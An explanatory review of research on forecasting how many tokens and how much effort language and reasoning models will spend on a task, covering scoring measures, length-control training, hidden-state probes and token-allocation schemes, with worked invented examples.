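# Can Language Models Forecast How Long and How Hard They Will Think?

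## What a forecast of reasoning effort is, and how it is scored

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece, called a token, at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning can take a few hundred tokens for one question and tens of thousands for another. A forecast of reasoning effort is an estimate of that number, made before the reasoning is finished.

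Most of the early interest came from people who run models for many users at once. Servers handle requests in batches, and hardware sits idle when short responses have to wait for the longest one. Many servers also set aside memory for the longest possible response and waste whatever the actual response doesn't use. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces most research on length forecasting to inefficiencies like these. Forecasts also matter to users because providers bill by the amount of text. A person overseeing an AI system might want a forecast too, because a run that has gone far past its expected length may have gone wrong.

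### From the prompt to the end marker

A language model writes its response in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The response stops when the software draws the end marker, which is also a token in the vocabulary.

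*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the length as L = min{t ≥ 1 : x_t = end}, where x_t is the token drawn at step t. L is the number of the first step at which the model draws the end marker. The procedure doesn't fix L beforehand, so a forecaster has to infer it from the prompt, the text so far or the model's internal activity.

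*Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes a reasoning model's response as having two parts. The model first writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, until it produces a marker that closes the reasoning. It then writes the answer, which depends on both the question and the trace, until it produces an end marker. The paper's method saves time by having the model draft its answer while it is still reasoning. The best moment to start the draft is shortly before the reasoning ends, but nobody knows in advance when that will be, so one version of the method drafts at several points along the way.

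An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons, calls a tool such as a command line, reads the result and reasons again until it stops. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to an answer, a failure or a cutoff. A run can span many responses, and its size depends on what one counts. *Task budgets*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for a security audit of some code. The model writes 5,000 tokens, ending in a tool call. The tool returns 2,800 tokens, and the model writes another 4,000. A second tool result adds 1,200 tokens, and the model finishes with a 6,000-token report.

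Whether a forecast of "the tokens this task will take" is right depends on which tokens are counted. In this example, the model has written 15,000 tokens in all. Anthropic's budget also counts the tool results, which brings the total to 19,000. The customer's software has sent about 20,800 tokens, because it resends the whole conversation with every request.

### What forecasters try to predict, and from what

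Length in tokens is the easiest quantity to measure exactly, and the bill rises with it. Time in minutes matters more to someone waiting, but it depends on the speed of the hardware, the load on the server and the time the tools take, as well as on the model's effort. The same number of tokens can take two minutes one day and five the next.

Difficulty is how hard a task is for a given model or for people. One way to measure it is the share of repeated attempts that fail. Hard tasks tend to take longer, but a model may write at length about an easy question or give a quick wrong answer to a hard one. A forecast can also give the probability that a run will succeed, such as 70%. A single outcome cannot show whether 70% was right, so researchers check calibration over many runs. About 70% of the runs with a 70% forecast should succeed.

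A forecast made before a run can use only the prompt. A forecast updated during the run can also use the text written so far, and its target is the remaining length, meaning the number of tokens still to come. Wang and colleagues treat both as a single problem, in which the forecaster estimates the remaining length from the prompt and the first t tokens. The forecast before the run is the case t = 0. Errors at different values of t are hard to compare because little text remains near the end of a run, so even a crude rule will have a small error there.

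Forecasts come from three sources. In self-prediction, the model estimates its own reasoning effort when prompted. A probe is a small predictor, usually linear, trained to estimate that effort from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each token. An outside forecaster is a separate statistical model trained on records of past runs. Wang and colleagues describe early examples of each. Some researchers prompted models to estimate their own response length, TRAIL attaches a light classifier to the model's hidden states, and S³ trains a small separate model to sort requests into length classes.

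A good score means something different for each source. Accurate self-predictions show that the model can report something about its coming effort. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, whether or not the model can report it. An accurate outside forecaster may show only that some kinds of task reliably take longer than others.

### Why a perfect forecaster still misses

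Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt produces reasoning of different lengths on different runs. One early draw can determine whether the reasoning is short or long. An operator can turn off the randomness by making the software always choose the most likely token, but Verma (2026) warns in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that even this does not guarantee identical output.

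Runs of the same prompt vary in length, so there is no single true length to forecast. Suppose five runs take 800, 900, 1,000, 1,300 and 4,000 tokens, and a forecaster who knows this spread perfectly has to name one number. The median, 1,000, is off by 720 tokens on average, and the mean, 1,600, is off by 960. No other number has a smaller average error than the median, so 720 tokens is the error floor for this prompt.

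Wang and colleagues explain why the median minimizes the expected absolute error. Raising a forecast a by one token increases the error by one on every run with L ≤ a and decreases it by one on every other run, so the expected error changes by 2·P(L ≤ a) − 1. This change is negative as long as fewer than half the runs fall at or below a, so raising the forecast lowers the expected error until it reaches the median.

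Wang and colleagues estimate the floor by running each prompt 16 times and averaging how far the response lengths fall from their median. They call this average the noise radius. For two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was typically 11 to 18% of the median length.

The run of 4,000 tokens in the invented example is there for a reason. Zheng and colleagues point out that the chance of drawing the end marker differs greatly between the routes a response can take. A model halfway through a structured data file, for instance, will hardly ever stop before the closing bracket. If a route has a fixed chance p of stopping at each step, the chance of still writing after n steps is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks very fast. But p varies between routes, and on a few it is close to zero. Zheng and colleagues assume that the density of such routes behaves like c·p^(α−1) for small p, with c and α positive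 constants. Averaging over all routes then gives, for large n,

P(L > n) ≈ c·Γ(α) / n^α

where Γ(α) is a fixed number once α is known. A power of n shrinks much more slowly than (1 − p)^n, so an occasional run will be many times the usual length. In their sample of chat prompts the 90th percentile averaged 4.6 times the median. This is their argument for forecasting a whole distribution instead of one number. It also complicates the overseer's job, because a very long run can be an ordinary draw from the tail.

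Only some published scores include the floor. On school mathematics problems, one of Wang and colleagues' predictors had an average error of 47 tokens when scored against the length of a single run, and 34 when scored against the median of 16 runs. Using the median removes most of the random variation from the target, but someone watching a single run still faces all of that variation.

Token limits also distort recorded lengths. Verma ran the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with a limit of 256 tokens, and every run hit the limit before reaching an answer, so the recorded length was always 256. These runs can't be used to score a forecast of how long the output would have been without the limit.

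### Scoring six invented runs

The same forecasts can score well on one of the usual measures of forecast quality and badly on another. In this invented example, the forecasts put the runs in nearly the right order, but each is only about a third of the actual value.

| Run | Forecast (tokens) | Actual (tokens) | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 900 | 3.0 |
| B | 600 | 1,500 | 2.5 |
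| C | 500 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| D | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2.7 |
| E | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3.0 |
| F | 4,000 | 12,000 | 3.0 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their direction. Here the errors range from 600 tokens on run A to 8,000 on run F, and the MAE is 2,917. This should be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast ought to beat. Guessing 3,000 tokens every time, the median of the six actual lengths, gives an MAE of 2,933, so on this measure the forecaster looks hardly better than a rule that ignores the tasks. Run F accounts for nearly half the total error, which is typical of MAE when a few runs are very long.

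Bias is the average miss with its sign kept. Here it is −2,917 tokens, the same size as the MAE, which happens only when every miss is in the same direction. With lengths this varied, a ratio is often easier to read. The geometric mean of the last column (the sixth root of the product of the six ratios) is 3.0. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well agents estimate their own working time, uses a version that ignores direction. For each task it divides the larger of the forecast and the outcome by the smaller, then it takes the geometric mean across tasks. That also gives 3.0 here. If half the forecasts were three times too high and half three times too low, this version would still give 3.0, but the ordinary geometric mean would be 1, indicating no bias.

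Correlation measures whether forecasts and outcomes rise together, with 1 as the maximum. The ordinary correlation in the example is 0.997. The rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.94 because the forecasts reverse B and C. Multiplying every forecast by three would change neither figure. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that forecasts can help a scheduler run short jobs first, but little evidence that they can predict a customer's bill.

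When the forecast is a range, it can be scored by interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. Suppose the forecaster had attached a 90% interval to each figure, running from half the forecast to double it. For run A that is 150 to 600 tokens, and the actual length was 900. All six outcomes fall outside their intervals, so coverage is 0% when it should be about 90%. Coverage needs to be read together with the width of the intervals, because a range from one token to a million would contain every outcome but be useless.

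The log-log slope measures how far forecasts grow when true effort grows. *AgentTime* fits the line

log(forecast) = α + β·log(actual) + error

and calls the slope β the compression exponent. (This α is the height of the line and has nothing to do with the α in the formula for long runs.) At β = 1 a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as large. At β = 0.5 a task that takes four times as long gets a forecast only twice as large. The six runs give a slope of 1.01, so these forecasts are low by a steady factor and are easy to repair. Multiplying them all by three cuts the MAE from 2,917 tokens to 217. In practice the factor would have to come from earlier runs, since taking it from the runs under test is cheating.

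If the forecasts had grown only with the square root of the actual length, from 1,500 tokens for run A to about 5,500 for run F, the ranking would be perfect and the MAE would fall to about 1,800. But the slope would be 0.5, with the shortest run overestimated and the longest underestimated by more than half. Multiplying every forecast by the same number would not fix this, and the error is worst on the long runs, where an overseer or a customer has most to lose.

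Even a perfect forecaster, one that predicts each task's typical length, can have a slope below 1, because actual lengths vary partly by chance. The longest runs in a sample tend to be ones that chance made longer than typical, so the forecasts for them look too low. If chance accounted for half the variance in log length, the perfect forecaster's slope would be about 0.5. Running each task several times and using the typical length of those runs reduces the problem.

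### Forecasting a length and obeying one

A model forecasts its reasoning effort when it answers a question such as "how many tokens will you need?" If the user instead says "use 1,000 tokens", that is an instruction, and a good result depends on how well the model adjusts its writing. *AgentTime* makes the same distinction for time, calling meeting a given time and knowing what a task needs "different skills". A forecast can accidentally become an instruction if the model sees its own figure while it works and steers towards it. *AgentTime* avoids this by taking the forecast in one run and measuring the working time in another, with no requested duration or time cap.

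Verma tested obedience separately by prompting Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning on school mathematics problems to a given number of tokens. The model used 433 tokens on average when asked for 256, 667 when asked for 512, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length therefore increased the actual length by only about 70%. A larger model in the same family showed the same pattern. Verma interprets this to mean that the problem largely determined how long the model reasoned, whatever the prompt asked for. If so, the length of a model's reasoning can be quite predictable even when the model is poor at keeping to a requested length.

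Operators who need a firm limit on reasoning can impose one from outside the model. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, a 2026 study of reasoning models on programming tasks, also found that stating a token budget in the prompt did not reliably limit reasoning. Inserting the marker that closes the reasoning at a chosen point gave more direct control, and this method does not require the model to forecast its reasoning length or follow a budget.

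Training can make a model follow length instructions much more closely. In *L1* (March 2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) after adding the words "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, with n varying from 100 to 4,000. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the response missed n. A miss of 1,000 tokens therefore lowered the reward by 0.3, a large penalty but smaller than the 1 point for a correct answer.

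On mathematics, the average response length was within about 3% of the length requested. This figure measures bias, so responses that ran over cancelled out those that ran short. The root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging so that misses don't cancel, was 18%. On types of questions not included in training, the average length was off by 20 to 40%.

L1 still did not forecast how much reasoning a problem needed, because the user chose the length. The version trained to hit an exact length used the same token budget on every problem, easy or hard. In an algebra example that Aggarwal and Welleck print, the model made an addition error and gave a wrong answer when asked for 512 tokens, but reached the right answer when asked for 3,600. Commercial developers have since offered looser controls of the same kind. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes settings from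 low to max as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". With Anthropic's task budgets, the model sees a running countdown and may occasionally exceed the budget.

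## Predicting length and difficulty from the question alone

L1 lets the user choose how long the model reasons, whereas an earlier method, TALE, relies on the model's own estimate. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, first ask the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens a complete and accurate response needs. They then give it the question again and tell it to think step by step in fewer tokens than that. On a word problem about a ship's return journey, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated 26 tokens and then wrote 68, compared with 271 without a budget.

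Across six sets of mathematics questions, TALE cut GPT-4o-mini's average response from 461 tokens to 149, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell more on college-level questions, from 78% to 70%. On the same college-level questions, o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the comparison, used 678 tokens instead of 1,164 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

These savings are weak evidence that the model can forecast its effort, because the estimate of 26 tokens worked as an instruction even though it was too low by a factor of 2.6. To judge the estimates, Han and colleagues list the budgets that still produce a right answer. Their ideal range is the third of those budgets that led the model to write the fewest tokens. About 61% of the model's estimates fell in this range, and the others missed it by 110 tokens on average. A random pick from the list would land in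 the range a third of the time, so the estimates carry some information.

Much of the saving, though, seems to come from putting any small number in the prompt, so the exact number may not matter much. In a separate test, Han and colleagues set the budget to a fixed fraction of the length the model would have written without one. Responses averaged 245 tokens with a budget of one quarter and 223 with a budget of one thirty-second. Too small a budget can even make the response longer. On one question, the model wrote 86 tokens with a budget of 50 and 157 tokens with a budget of 10.

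### Fuel Gauge and the idea that the prompt sets the length

Verma suspected that the problem largely determines how long a model reasons. In *Fuel Gauge*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly hypothesize that a hidden quantity, which depends only on the prompt, sets the length of the reasoning trace. A forecaster could then predict the length before the first token. They model a trace as a Bernoulli process in which every token has the same independent chance p of ending the reasoning, as Zheng and colleagues do for a single route. The average length is then 1/p, so a p of 0.0002 gives an average of 5,000 tokens.

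Taken literally, this process would make length nearly impossible to forecast. A Bernoulli process is memoryless, so after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the expected remaining length would still be 5,000 tokens. The median trace would have about 3,470 tokens, and traces would differ from that median by about 3,470 tokens on average, so the error floor would be 100% of the median. Wang and colleagues measured a floor of 11 to 18% for their two models, so real traces are evidently much more regular.

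The second hypothesis in *Fuel Gauge* depends on this regularity. Yang and colleagues propose that the hidden states contain a "fuel level" that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the reasoning ends. A memoryless process would have no such countdown, so the two hypotheses can't both be literally true, and the working system relies on the second.

A small network with about 82,000 parameters takes the model's last eight hidden states from one middle layer and estimates a fuel level, the fraction of the reasoning that remains. Yang and colleagues trained it on just 200 traces, where the correct level at token i of a trace of N tokens is 1 − i/N. The system then fits a straight line, starting from 1, through the levels estimated so far and forecasts that the reasoning will end where the line reaches zero. If the level has fallen steadily to 0.9 by token 1,000, the forecast is 10,000 tokens in total.

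Every trace starts at a fuel level of 1, so Fuel Gauge has no slope to extrapolate until the model has begun to reason. It therefore doesn't forecast from the prompt alone, despite what its first hypothesis may suggest. Its early forecasts are also sensitive to small errors. At token 100 of a 10,000-token trace, the correct level is 0.99, and a reading of 0.98 would put the end at token 5,000.

Yang and colleagues score the forecast at every token of every trace, then divide the total error by the total of the correct values. For Qwen3-8B on graduate-level science questions, Fuel Gauge's error was 27%, compared with 50% for always guessing the mean length and 58% for training the same small network to output the length directly. On questions about short videos, Fuel Gauge's error rose to 45–50%. The baselines' errors exceeded 300% because they carried over lengths from training questions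 that needed far longer traces. All these figures combine early and late forecasts, so they don't measure how accurate the forecast is near the start of a trace.

The system also reduced the server's memory allocations per response from 533 to 40 on the science questions. This is weaker evidence for the value of forecasting than it looks, because the standard software reserves space for only 16 tokens at a time. A rule that doubled the reserved space whenever it ran out would need about 11 allocations for a response of that length without any forecast, though it could leave up to half the memory idle.

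A steering experiment is more persuasive. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the hidden states to raise or lower the fuel reading, the traces became longer or shorter almost in proportion. The reading apparently reflects something that affects when the model stops, not just how much text it has written.

Yang and colleagues also claim that the process doesn't depend on the particular text a model generates. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, found strong evidence against this. They took traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solving school mathematics problems, using only traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright". They replaced that opening word with "To", kept the rest of the first 50 tokens, and let the model continue. The average remaining length fell from 1,609 tokens to 275, while accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 86.3%. Even when they kept 200 tokens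 and changed only the first, the remaining length fell from 1,461 to 419.

The opening word mattered much less on programming problems, where the same kind of swap shortened the rest of the trace by 5 to 13%. Liu and colleagues also tested only three models, all from one family. But on the mathematics problems, a single early token could change the length nearly sixfold. A forecaster given only the prompt has to average over the possible openings, which it could avoid by waiting for the first token.

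### Does harder mean longer?

Across several model families and many text, image and video benchmarks, traces were longer where accuracy was lower. Yang and colleagues based their first hypothesis on this pattern, using accuracy as a stand-in for difficulty. They suggest that training pushes models to reason only as long as a problem requires.

"Difficulty" covers several things, and they don't all lengthen the reasoning. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) separated two of them using tasks that can be represented by a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules. The two are the number of steps the machine takes and the number of states it needs. Deciding whether the string 00110 has an even number of ones, for example, takes five steps (one per digit) and two states (even and odd). Lee and colleagues generated versions of ten such tasks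 with more steps or more states. For each version, they looked for the response length at which a model was most often right, which they call the critical length.

Across 11 models of up to 685 billion parameters, the critical length rose with the number of steps (average correlation 0.80). Its correlation with the number of states was weak on average (0.23) and ranged from −0.88 to 0.84 across individual models. A task with more states to distinguish can therefore be harder without needing a longer response. Lee and colleagues also found different critical lengths for tasks with similar accuracy, so how often a model fails isn't enough to determine how long it should reason.

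Accuracy fell beyond the critical length. Because Lee and colleagues let the lengths vary on their own, this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model may instead write more because it has already made a mistake and is backtracking.

The word swaps by Liu and colleagues are a better test of cause because they change the length deliberately. The researchers ran the swaps on harder mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, again keeping the first 50 tokens. When they lengthened short traces, the remaining length rose from 333 tokens to 1,786 and accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.4%. When they shortened long traces by swapping in "First", the remaining length fell from 2,960 tokens to 1,652 and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.1%. On average, more reasoning helped the short traces a lot and the long ones a little, although a new opening word may change the style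 of the reasoning as well as its length.

A forecast of the critical length can still be useful. Lee and colleagues predicted it from a task's numbers of steps and states, using a linear formula that explained about 65% of the variance. Keeping only the responses close to the predicted length raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points, depending on the model. But they knew the numbers of steps and states because they had generated the tasks, and an ordinary question doesn't come with that information.

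### Sharing out a fixed pool of tokens

An operator with a limited supply of tokens needs to know which questions would benefit most from them. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to predict this before the model writes anything. They ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used on GSM8K, a set of about 8,700 school mathematics problems, and generated 100 traces for each problem. Every 16 tokens, up to 256, they inserted a sentence that forced the model to give a final answer. The share of correct answers at each of these 16 points gives a curve showing the chance of success at each token budget.

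This curve measures how much additional tokens help, not how long the model would reason without a limit. Without one, the model often writes over 1,000 tokens on these problems, so even the largest budget here cuts off most of that reasoning.

Brown and colleagues tried to predict the curve in two ways. First, they trained a small network on the hidden states that the model computes while reading the question. Of the model's 28 layers, the 16th gave the best predictions, which had a correlation of 0.74 with outcomes. They also fine-tuned the model itself to predict the curve from the question text, but the correlation was only 0.44. If these figures pool all 16 budgets, part of each correlation reflects the budget rather than differences between questions, because the chance of success tends to rise with the budget on any question.

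They then simplified the task to sorting questions into easy, medium and hard. "Easy" meant that the model succeeded at least 84% of the time with 256 tokens, and "hard" meant at most 18%. A fine-tuned classifier classified 66.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 41.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given one labelled example of each class. But 59% of the test questions were medium, so always answering "medium" would have come within eight points of the classifier and far ahead of o4-mini. The labels also reflect difficulty for one small model. The "hard" example given to o4-mini requires only multiplying three sprints by three sessions by 60 metres.

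Brown and colleagues share out the tokens with a greedy algorithm. Every question starts with 16 tokens. The algorithm then gives the next 16 to the question whose predicted chance of success would rise the most, and repeats this until no tokens are left. In this invented example, three questions share 144 tokens, an average of 48 each.

| Question | 16 tokens | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
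| A (easy) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| B (medium) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| C (hard) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Giving each question its first 16 tokens leaves 96, enough for six more steps. The first two steps go to A, with gains of 0.40 and 0.30. A's next gain would be only 0.08, so the other four go to B, with gains of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. The final budgets are 48, 80 and 16 tokens, and the expected number of right answers is 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.00 = 1.50. An equal split would give 0.80 + 0.35 + 0.04 = 1.19.

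The gain depends on accurate forecasts. If the forecaster mixed up B and C, then C would get 80 tokens and B would get 16. The expected number of right answers would drop to 0.95, which is lower than with an equal split.

With the network's predictions, the greedy algorithm was more accurate than equal budgets when the average was below roughly 96 tokens per question, but less accurate once the average passed 96 to 128. With larger budgets, an equal split already gives most questions enough tokens, so bad forecasts lower accuracy more than good ones raise it. Allocating by the three difficulty classes worked better. At an average of 96 tokens, Brown and colleagues report up to 7.9 percentage points more accuracy than equal budgets, which closed more than half the gap to an oracle allocator that knows the true curves.

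Brown and colleagues attribute the advantage of the cruder forecast to its resistance to noise. The method of allocating tokens may also contribute. For the three classes, their published procedure tries every combination of budgets, while the greedy algorithm looks only one step ahead. Suppose question C stayed at zero through 64 tokens and then jumped to 0.90 at 80. The greedy algorithm would never give C any tokens, because none of the earlier steps brings a gain, although giving C 80 tokens and B 16 would raise the expected total from 1.50 to 1.75. The oracle also uses the greedy algorithm, so a better allocation than the oracle's may exist.

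Maximizing the number of right answers when tokens are scarce means using almost none of them on the hard questions. This is a poor policy if the hard questions are the important ones.

### Forecasting what more thinking is worth

The curves in Predictive Scheduling stay fixed once the model starts to reason. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FORC*, update a similar curve along the way. They attach a small network to a reasoning model and train it to predict ψ(t), the expected reward if the model thinks for up to t more tokens and then answers. For a question with one right answer, ψ(t) is the chance of getting it right. The user sets a price per token, λ. If R is the estimated chance that the best answer so far is right, more thinking is worthwhile when, for some t,

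ψ(t) · (1 − R) − λt > 0

Suppose R is 0.5 and λ is 0.0001. If another 2,000 tokens would give a 0.8 chance of a right answer, the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the model should continue. If the chance is 0.3, the left side is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and the model should stop unless some other t does better.

A length forecast can't show whether more tokens are worth generating. A model might write 6,000 more tokens rechecking an answer it already has, or 6,000 on a problem it will never solve. The forecast length is the same in both cases, and the extra tokens are of little use in either. On another problem, the next 500 tokens might contain the step that determines the answer.

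Zabounidis and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with at most 8,192 thinking tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, stopping by this rule used 26% less computation than fixed cutoffs at the same accuracy (the conference abstract of *Re-FORC* gives the saving as up to 24%). The forecasts improved as the reasoning went on, so the forecast from the question alone was the least reliable. The network also sometimes predicted more success than the model could achieve, an error that keeps runs going when they should be stopped.

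### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Yang and colleagues tested Fuel Gauge on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues used one model and one set of problems. *OUTLETS* (2026), another study of length prediction, includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model with about 30 billion parameters. It describes reasoning models as harder to predict because their output is longer and more variable.

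The effect of model size on forecast accuracy is unclear even within this range. Re-FORC's forecasts were better for larger models. Fuel Gauge's error fell from 32% to 27% between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter text models, but rose from 29% to 31% between the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models that also process images. Neither result is enough to guess how accurate forecasts would be for a model many times larger whose traces run to tens of thousands of tokens.

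The difficulty labels don't carry over to other models either. A much stronger model would solve nearly all of GSM8K, leaving the "hard" class almost empty, so a forecaster needs new training data for each model. With a commercial model, usually only the developer can read the hidden states. Outsiders have to work from the question text, which gave Brown and colleagues their weaker forecast of the success curve.

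## Reading the remaining length from hidden states

Fuel Gauge uses a small network to read the hidden states while the model writes. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A linear probe can compute very little by itself, so if it forecasts well, the hidden states must already contain information about the remaining length in a simple form.

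### Two probes and two baselines

The first probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates T, the total length of the response. The second reads the hidden state at every token t of the response and estimates the remaining length,

r = T − t

After 50 tokens of a 200-token response, for example, r is 150. (Some other probes estimate percentage progress instead, much as Fuel Gauge does.) Both probes take in the hidden states of all the model's layers at once, more than 130,000 numbers per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training changes only the probes' weights, not the model's.

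Merzouk and colleagues compare the probes with two baselines. One always predicts the median. The other, a countdown, starts from the first probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token written. If the first estimate is 180 tokens for a response that turns out to have 200, the countdown will be at 130 after 50 tokens, when 150 remain. The error stays at 20 because the countdown doesn't use the content of the response to correct the first estimate. The second probe must be more accurate than the countdown to show that later hidden states add information.

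The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. Two are artificial tasks, counting up to a number and counting down from it, where the prompt fixes the length exactly. The other five are GSM8K, competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions with reasoning (MMLU-Pro), problems that call for long reasoning (OpenThoughts) and short factual questions (TriviaQA). The table gives each error for Llama divided by the error of the constant median, so a figure below 1 means a smaller error than the median's. The last column gives the share of test responses that Merzouk and colleagues excluded for reaching the 1,024-token limit.

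| Dataset | Total length, from the prompt | Remaining length, countdown | Remaining length, probe | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Counting down | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0% |
| GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.5% |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 16% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 14% |
| OpenThoughts | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.82 | not recorded |

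### What the probe knows before the first token

Across the three models, the first probe's error on the natural-language datasets was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always predicting the median. For Llama on GSM8K, its average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the median.

Chance accounts for much of the remaining error, so this result is better than it looks. Merzouk and colleagues generated ten responses to each GSM8K test question and found that a response's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The floor, meaning the lowest average error any forecaster could achieve, is probably slightly lower, since a median of nine responses is only an estimate. Using the median of all ten gives 30.0 tokens, which is slightly too low because each response helps set the median it is compared with. If the floor is 34.8 tokens, the probe achieved 69%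 of the possible improvement over the constant median.

The question's wording contains some of the information. A regression that used only the question's length and vocabulary missed by 50.5 tokens. That achieves half of the probe's improvement over the median, and the hidden states add the other half.

In *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (2026), Shi, Yan and colleagues measured the floor for a larger model, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. They generated 200 responses to each of 300 chat prompts. For most prompts the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of about 15% of the mean. For a bell curve, the smallest possible average error is

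σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

The average σ was 162 tokens, so even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 130 tokens on average. A small network that read the prompt's hidden states came close to this minimum error, as did several more elaborate designs. This suggests that better predictors could reduce the error only slightly on these prompts unless they also read the response.

Merzouk and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment once on Qwen3-32B and found the signal there too. This isn't evidence of a trend with model size, because the smaller models in the comparison come from other families.

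For reasoning models, the best evidence comes from *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH, the predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual number across a range of models, and 0.84 in the headline case. But MATH mixes very easy problems with very hard ones, so a probe that could only tell the two apart would score well.

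Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about the length and other features of responses. But a model could represent a question's topic and difficulty for other reasons, and a probe could use those representations to forecast length well even if the model had no plan. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" when describing their own results.

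### Does the forecast improve along the way?

The second probe, which reads the hidden state at every token, forecast better than reading it once and counting down in 10 of the 14 natural-language combinations of model and dataset. The gain was clear for all three models on GSM8K. The countdown was slightly better for both Llama and Olmo on MMLU-Pro and on OpenThoughts, which is the closest of the seven datasets to the work of a reasoning model.

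As a control, Merzouk and colleagues trained a copy of the second probe after shuffling the correct answers within each response, so that it could learn a response's average remaining length but not how that length shrinks. The copy missed by 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe and 70.2 for the constant median. The real probe clearly tracks position in the response, but so does the countdown, so this control can't show that the probe learns anything new from the text.

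The probes also depend on the kind of task they were trained for. Merzouk and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets and compared it with the new dataset's median, a demanding standard because the probe has never seen that median. Probes trained on natural language beat the median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28, both times when a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down. The number in a counting prompt determines the length, so a probe can succeed by reading that number, which doesn't help with an algebra problem.

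Transfer was inconsistent even between natural-language datasets. With Llama, a probe trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on OpenThoughts had 0.78 times the error of always predicting the median, but one trained on OpenThoughts and tested on GSM8K had 1.54 times the error. Perhaps a probe trained on long responses keeps predicting long ones. Anyone using such a probe would first have to test it on their own tasks.

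### Larger predictors

Linear probes are useful for finding out what the hidden states contain, but an operator who only wants an accurate number can use a more complicated predictor. *When Will the Tokens End?* (Piotrowski, Bystroński et al., 2025) had already forecast the remaining length with a network that treats the model's layers as connected points in a graph. The study used 1,000 prompts, and most responses had no more than 150 tokens. The average error was 9.5 tokens for Gemma-7B, 13.6 for Mistral-7B and 25.4 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.3, 18.4 and 27.8 for TRAIL, the earlier classifier.

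Piotrowski and colleagues report no baseline that always predicts the median, so some of this accuracy may only reflect how short the responses were. They also report average relative errors as low as 0.5%, which is hard to reconcile with errors of 9 to 14 tokens on responses that short.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, assume that some prompt tokens are more useful than others for predicting output length. At each prompt token i, they compute the entropy H_i, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. They then average the hidden states with weights proportional to exp(H_i), so the most uncertain positions count most, and a small network predicts the length from this average. On their own benchmark, ForeLen, they report an average error 29% lower than that of the best earlier method.

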